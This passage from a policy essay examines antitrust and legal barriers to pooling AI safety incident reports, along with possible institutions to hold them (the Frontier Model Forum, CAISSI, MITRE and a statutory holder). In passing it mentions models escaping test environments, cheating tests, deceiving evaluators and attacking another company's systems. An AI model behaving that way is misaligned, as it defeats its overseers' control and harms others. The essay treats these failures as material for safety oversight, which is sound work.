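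These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay falls short of a deal to delay products. The lawsuit does not challenge data pooling. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking the government to regulate. On that view, a developer could tell CAISSI what had gone wrong and ask for a rule.

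But the lawsuit shows how a plaintiff could use a pool. If the four companies had also received confidential bulletins about each other's failures, the plaintiffs could have cited a private channel as well as public statements, and they would probably have demanded the bulletins as evidence. Amodei had seen the difficulty himself, and wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them.

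### Do developers have reason to worry?

Some of the best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. American developers have a common interest in stopping Chinese competitors from distilling their models. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security. If lawyers are that careful about an outside threat, they will probably be more careful about reports on their own companies' unreleased models.

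The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary researchers at rival developers without some form of official protection. Employees have said much the same in private meetings, according to a Just Security article. Its authors are not neutral, since they developed a proposal for an exemption and support the bill that followed. They also acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. It is more comfortable for a company to blame antitrust law than to admit that it doesn't want to help its competitors, so the employees' statements don't prove that developers would share freely if the law allowed it.

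Many antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. Even Felstead, who wants Congress or the agencies to remove the legal uncertainty, expects most exchanges of incident reports to be lawful under the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported the views of unnamed experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another argued that developers had already shown they could not be relied on to put safety first, and that the government should regulate them instead.

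The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new models. An expert who opposes an exemption for such agreements might not object to a pool of near-miss reports. Much of the public argument mixes the two, which weakens the case for the pool because a joint slowdown is far harder to defend.

A formal pool could also use legal tools that don't suit informal cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture with the government can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than three times those losses. The act also requires courts to judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and it covers collecting and analyzing research information. It excludes agreements to restrict output and generally excludes exchanges of prices and costs that the research doesn't require.

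According to Just Security, the act is of little use to AI developers because fast-moving researchers often can't wait for formal contracts. That is a fair objection for quick, informal exchanges, but a permanent pool would need a written contract anyway. Its members could register once and then exchange reports for years, though they would still need advice on whether a venture run by a federal agency qualified.

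The members could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. In 2014 the department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, a security company that planned a platform for sharing data on cyberattacks and defences. Such reviews often take months, which is too slow in an emergency but acceptable for an institution that would take at least that long to set up. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, but developers would learn from it which kinds of finding worried the department.

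### What the 2026 bill would protect

A bill in the U.S. Congress would provide a stronger defence. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026, and H.R. 9914 is its House companion. At the end of July, AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed no Senate action since the bill's introduction.

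The bill would let companies exchange information about six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
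- weaknesses that could let outsiders gain access to a model and cause such harm, or let those four countries gain access at all.

An agent's escape from a test environment would fit the fourth category fairly well, and the bill expressly includes risks during training and testing. The bill also covers the potential for harm, so a near miss could qualify. Other safety data would fall outside the six categories. For example, AISI works on fraud and child sexual abuse, but a report about a model that helped with either would not obviously fit any category.

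Companies would have to share in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. Recipients would need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. A developer might let its security engineers read the pool's bulletins but keep them from the staff who set prices. It would be harder to keep the bulletins from affecting release dates, because an engineer who learns of a serious fault may need to tell the product team to wait. The bill does not protect exchanges of prices or costs, so an analyst would have to delete the cost of a failed training run from an incident report.

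The protection would be an affirmative defence, so a company accused of an antitrust violation would have to prove that it more likely than not met the conditions. But it might first have to give the plaintiffs its emails, bulletins and incident reports, and a company that joined the pool to keep those private might find disclosure nearly as bad as losing.

The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an exchange if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the exchange seemed likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground might apply to a pool that circulated working instructions for defeating safeguards and stored them carelessly.

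Under a separate provision of the bill, companies could agree to postpone or limit a model for security reasons if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval. If a pooled finding persuaded several developers to delay a model, they could lawfully agree to do so together. The bill would keep the notices from public release under FOIA, but it has no equivalent rule for incident reports sent to CAISSI.

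### Would a channel through an institute qualify?

The bill protects exchanges among "non-Federal entities", and CAISSI is a federal agency. On a narrow reading, the bill covers a report that OpenAI sends directly to Anthropic but not one that CAISSI receives from OpenAI and passes on to Anthropic.

To win under Section 1, a plaintiff relying on that reading would have to show that the developers had agreed to exchange information and that CAISSI merely passed it on. But that would undercut the reading, because two developers exchanging information are two non-federal entities doing what the bill allows, and the bill does not say that they must do it directly. If OpenAI was only informing its government, there was probably no agreement among competitors.

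A court might well accept this, but the bill is meant to spare companies that legal uncertainty. The sponsors could remove it by adding that the exchange may take place "directly or through a Federal agency".

AISI fits less clearly under the bill. The bill takes its definition of a non-federal entity from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which excludes foreign powers, and AISI is part of a British ministry. Developers could still make the argument about indirect exchange, since they would be the ones exchanging information. But a judge might hesitate to accept it when Congress had borrowed a definition that deliberately excludes foreign governments. A private non-profit such as MITRE would count as a non-federal entity without needing this argument.

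The 2015 law also has an antitrust exemption, which the sponsors used as a model for theirs. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the exemption the following year. It lets private entities share signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. An AI developer might use it to warn others about hackers trying to steal its models, and Felstead thinks it could also cover some safety research. A model that cheats on a test or ignores its instructions, however, is harder to describe as a cybersecurity threat.

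A pool that needs several years of reports to find patterns can't depend on the older law either, because Congress renews it a few months at a time. It was due to expire in September 2025, lapsed for about six weeks that autumn, and then continued through temporary extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. Developers would have to check that it was in force before relying on it.

### The position in Britain

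AISI would also have to consider British law. The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition in the United Kingdom. A company may take part in a concerted practice without making an agreement, by accepting a competitor's confidential plans and staying in the market, because the authorities presume that it will take account of what it has learned. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

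The Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance treats an exchange through a third party much like a direct one. As in America, old or combined data are usually safer than recent data about a single company. The prohibition probably wouldn't apply to AISI, because it performs a public function and doesn't sell anything, but it would still apply to the developers.

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies that pooled lessons about safeguards, without release dates or product plans, would have a good case. But they would have to judge for themselves before joining whether the pool met the conditions, and the burden of proving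 that it did would fall on them.

Britain's competition authority lets companies discuss planned environmental agreements with it informally. If a plan raises no competition concerns, or the companies resolve them, the authority does not expect to fine them later. It could make the same offer to AI developers without new legislation.

Ministers also have the stronger power to exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used it in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Such an order could protect a pool run by AISI in Britain, but it would not stop an American subscriber from suing the same companies in California.

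## Would another body do the job better?

Several other bodies already collect some of the safety data a pool would need, but none does the whole job. The developers' own association passes information between rivals, but some important companies aren't members. California, New York and the European Union can compel companies to report but give them little back. The most promising arrangement would have an institute such as CAISSI or AISI analyse the data while a separate body holds them, protected by statute.

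### The developers' own channel

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI companies, runs the closest thing to a pool today. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to repair a safeguard or design a test.

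So the companies already have a return step. The Forum credits it with concrete improvements at member companies, but its public updates don't describe any of them, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the sharing has helped.

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, nor any startup is a member. CAISSI has a testing agreement with xAI, so it can reach at least one developer outside the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

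The agreement suits reports of jailbreaks better than reports of mistakes by a company's own engineers, such as a badly configured test environment. A jailbreak is plainly a weakness in a model, but a member could keep quiet about an engineering mistake without breaking any promise. The Forum describes its exchange as confidential but doesn't mention de-identification. If members can see who sent what, they will probably share outsiders' attacks more readily than their own failures.

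Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that antitrust caution limits what members discuss (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for guidance on what export-control law lets companies share and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including developers' links with CAISI, because that would be quicker than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in strengthening them, but he is probably right about speed, since the Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year working out what they could share.

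Some members sound less worried about antitrust. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Subscribers sued all three companies that month.

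The same three companies plan a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would reportedly set standards for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. A shared definition of a near miss would help any pool of safety data. But the companies have modelled the body on FINRA, which can fine the American brokerage firms it oversees. If the new authority could also punish its members, they would have the same reason to withhold data from it as from a regulator.

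### What the law can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, but the office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

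Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. These could be more informative than the incident reports, because a company has to write them even when nothing has gone badly wrong.

From January 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. An engineer might learn little from it, since a failure in February could take until the following January to appear, with most of the technical detail removed. If California receives only two or three incident reports in a year, readers may also be able to guess which companies sent them.

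New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for a first report:

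- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code also calls for data on near misses that seem connected to an incident, which is more than California requires. European officials must protect trade secrets but may use the reports in their own work. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the office to send combined lessons back to developers.

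The public knows little about what these laws have produced, apart from OpenAI's notice to the European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. California's first summary will give some idea of how many incidents meet the state's definition.

A legal duty can force companies to file reports they would rather not write. It also covers companies that would never join a voluntary pool. SpaceXAI, for example, has to obey California's law even though it isn't in the Forum. But a lawyer who knows that the attorney general may read a report has good reason to include only what the law requires. The first things cut would include an engineer's guesses about the cause and her list of fixes that didn't work, which are what a rival's engineers would most want to read.

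The Forum adds in its May 2026 brief that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to the government. It also warns that a very broad definition could make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. The Forum's members would have to obey these rules, so they presumably prefer narrow ones. Still, the Forum's proposal is close to aviation's system, with compulsory reports of serious incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses.

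### The clearinghouse and the auditors

The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and federal agencies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, would exchange information about potential vulnerabilities. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that officials still had to work out how the clearinghouse would work.

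Companies can pool reports of software flaws fairly easily, because the flaw is usually in someone else's product and reporting it doesn't embarrass the company that found it. A clearinghouse could have reported the flaws that OpenAI's models exploited in the Hugging Face incident to whoever could fix them, but it would not have explained why the models attacked another company or why OpenAI was slow to notice.

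The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could produce more of that information. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a company team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

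In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, including ones to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

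Auditors could see things that voluntary reports leave out. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether a company had recorded all its near misses. A firm that audited three developers might notice that all three had made the same mistake. But an outside firm can also cause a mistake, as Irregular did at Meta, and a firm with several clients could repeat it at each of them.

The published terms don't require auditors to pool their findings. Each auditor will report to its client's board, and audit contracts normally forbid using one client's secrets in work for another. The developers could add the same exception to the confidentiality terms of every contract, letting auditors send de-identified findings to a common intermediary. The intermediary would then learn of some failures that nobody had reported, much as ASIAS does from flight recorders. For antitrust reasons, the exception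 would have to exclude release dates and other plans.

California may go further than the accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state unveiled proposals in November that included independent monitors for AI labs. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, and that one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". The task force could still decide to send incident reports to a body that returns lessons to developers.

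| Channel | Who contributes | What they report | Who sees it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, voluntarily | Other members | Information from other members |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency office, which may pass it on within government | A yearly summary from 2027 |
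| New York | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, from 2027 | An office in the financial regulator | No technical bulletins for developers |
| European Union | Makers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | No required summary for developers |
| Federal clearinghouse | AI companies and agencies | Software vulnerabilities | Participants | Information about flaws |
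| Accord auditors | Six signatories | Whether safety controls work | The company's own board | Nothing from other companies |

No voluntary channel yet includes every important developer. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but have not signed the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the accord but are not in the Forum.

### A national laboratory, or MITRE itself

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC, the type of privately run centre through which MITRE serves the FAA. The laboratory would study and test AI models. It could pay more than a government office can, which would help it recruit, since AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the usual federal cap. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full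 version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

The proposal doesn't include a data pool, and the laboratory would be a poor place for one because it would also help Commerce decide which AI models might need export controls. Commerce imposed such controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, so a developer would be reluctant to send data on its worst failures to the people advising on the next decision. The laboratory would need to drop that task or let another body hold the data.

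The Commerce Department already sponsors one FFRDC, a cybersecurity centre that MITRE operates. Using it could save the year and a half that a new centre usually takes to set up. A model's escape from a test environment might fit the centre's remit, but a model deceiving its evaluators would be harder to describe as a cybersecurity problem.

MITRE has taken the aviation model into other fields. In 2012 it helped the US health department launch the Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership, in which federal and state agencies, private insurers and law enforcement sent data to MITRE for analysis. MITRE says its analyses saved the partners hundreds of millions of dollars. But letting law enforcement join was an advantage there because the partners were looking for other people's fraud, whereas AI developers would be reporting their own mistakes.

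The car industry is a better comparison. In 2018 carmakers and the federal road safety agency agreed to share data through a MITRE prototype, which first studied how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. Eight carmakers contributed to its first large study, published in 2022. That is not many more than the number of frontier developers, and the carmakers compete directly. However, they pooled data about a safety feature they wanted customers to value, which is easier than sharing accounts of failure.

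MITRE's Asia-Pacific project involved several governments. It began in 2017 with Singapore, the Philippines, Indonesia and Japan, which also paid for it. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* explains that the region has no single regulator, so the partners had to agree on how to protect data under different national rules. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, wrote the rules for sharing, and MITRE analysed the data. Early work on collision risks found that near misses were more common around national borders, a pattern that an analyst with data from only one country might not have seen. An Anglo-American AI pool would face the same kind of legal differences, though with only two governments.

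MITRE also launched a scheme for AI, called AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. Organisations can submit incidents and receive anonymised information about other incidents. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The companies that worked with MITRE on the wider project included banks, security firms and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scheme therefore gives MITRE some practice in handling AI incidents, mostly from companies that use AI, but it doesn't show that frontier developers would trust MITRE with theirs.

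### Splitting the work

MITRE has more experience of holding competitors' data, while CAISSI and AISI know more about frontier models. A divided design would use both:

1. A developer reports a near miss to a holder, an independent non-profit that doesn't test, license or buy AI models.
2. The holder checks the report with the developer and de-identifies it.
3. Evaluators at the institute study this version and try to reproduce the failure on models they already test. Any further questions go back through the holder.
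4. The holder checks that the institute's findings don't give away the source, then sends them to every contributor. A more general version goes to the public.

The institute would then have no report naming its source that a minister, prosecutor or journalist could request. An experienced evaluator might still recognise a model from the way it failed, so the institute's staff would also have to promise not to try to identify the source.

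In Britain, a charity could be the holder. One called CHIRP already collects confidential safety reports from people in aviation and shipping.

Contracts could set up most of this, but binding a court, a prosecutor or Congress would take a statute. A useful model is the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, under which hospitals voluntarily send reports of errors to outside organisations that analyse them. The reports are generally exempt from subpoenas, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests, with narrow exceptions that include some criminal cases. The exemption doesn't cover a patient's original medical record, so a hospital can't hide that evidence by putting it in a report.

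A similar statute for AI would need clauses on:

- Scope. It should cover near misses during training, testing and internal use as well as incidents that harm someone.
- Secrecy. Reports and draft findings should be exempt from public requests at both the holder and the institute.
- Enforcement. No agency should use a report to punish its sender or restrict its models, including through export controls. The law should list any exceptions, such as serious crimes, in advance.
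- Lawsuits. Plaintiffs should not be able to obtain the report, but the developer's original logs should stay within their reach.
- Access by officials. Ministers, White House staff and intelligence agencies should see only de-identified findings, except in a defined emergency. The holder should record each exception and tell the developer.
- Antitrust. The law should protect exchanges that pass through the holder or the institute, provided that they leave out prices, costs and release plans.
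- Warnings. The holder should have to send findings back, with a short deadline for urgent ones, and no official should be able to block them.
- Independence. The holder's director should have a fixed term, and the government should need a stated cause to remove them.
- Leaks. Anyone who discloses a report or deliberately identifies its source should face a penalty.
- Closure. If the holder shuts down, the law should say who destroys or inherits its records.

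A statute would protect reports only in the country that passed it. If both institutes took part, each country would need its own law, or the holder would have to keep the named reports in whichever country protected them better.

### Cost, delay, theft and money

Two organisations cost more than one, and passing questions between them takes time. The Federation's estimate for a small laboratory is several times CAISSI's appropriation, though the estimated sum would pay for a good deal of research. A holder that only checked and de-identified reports should cost less. Croxton and colleagues' estimate for their incident hub is probably a better guide to its cost.

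The delay could be worse than the cost. MITRE's feasibility study for the Asia-Pacific project began in 2013, four years before the project did. The national database meant to combine hospitals' reports under the 2005 act released its first data in 2019. Frontier developers may replace their models several times before Congress passes a law. Part of the protection might come sooner, since legislators had reportedly added the antitrust bill to the annual defence bill by September. A pilot could also start under contracts alone. Developers would share less sensitive material, such as signs of attack, and wait for a statute before sending reports of their own failures.

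Records of failed safeguards would attract spies, because they may also show how to defeat those safeguards. In 2024 MITRE disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into one of its research networks. Dividing the work would also create a second target. The holder could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving full logs with the developers, deleting developers' names once it had no more questions for them, and keeping its records off the internet. Without the names, though, it could not send each developer a private benchmark like the ones MITRE sends airlines.

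A holder outside government may still depend on government money. In April 2025 MITRE's federal contract to run the CVE programme, the world's main catalogue of software vulnerabilities, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. An administration that disliked a holder's findings could let its contract lapse without breaking any promise of independence. Fees from developers would reduce that risk, but the largest companies could then threaten to leave. Congress could instead fund the holder for several years at once, or require developers to pay a fixed charge whether or not they liked the findings.
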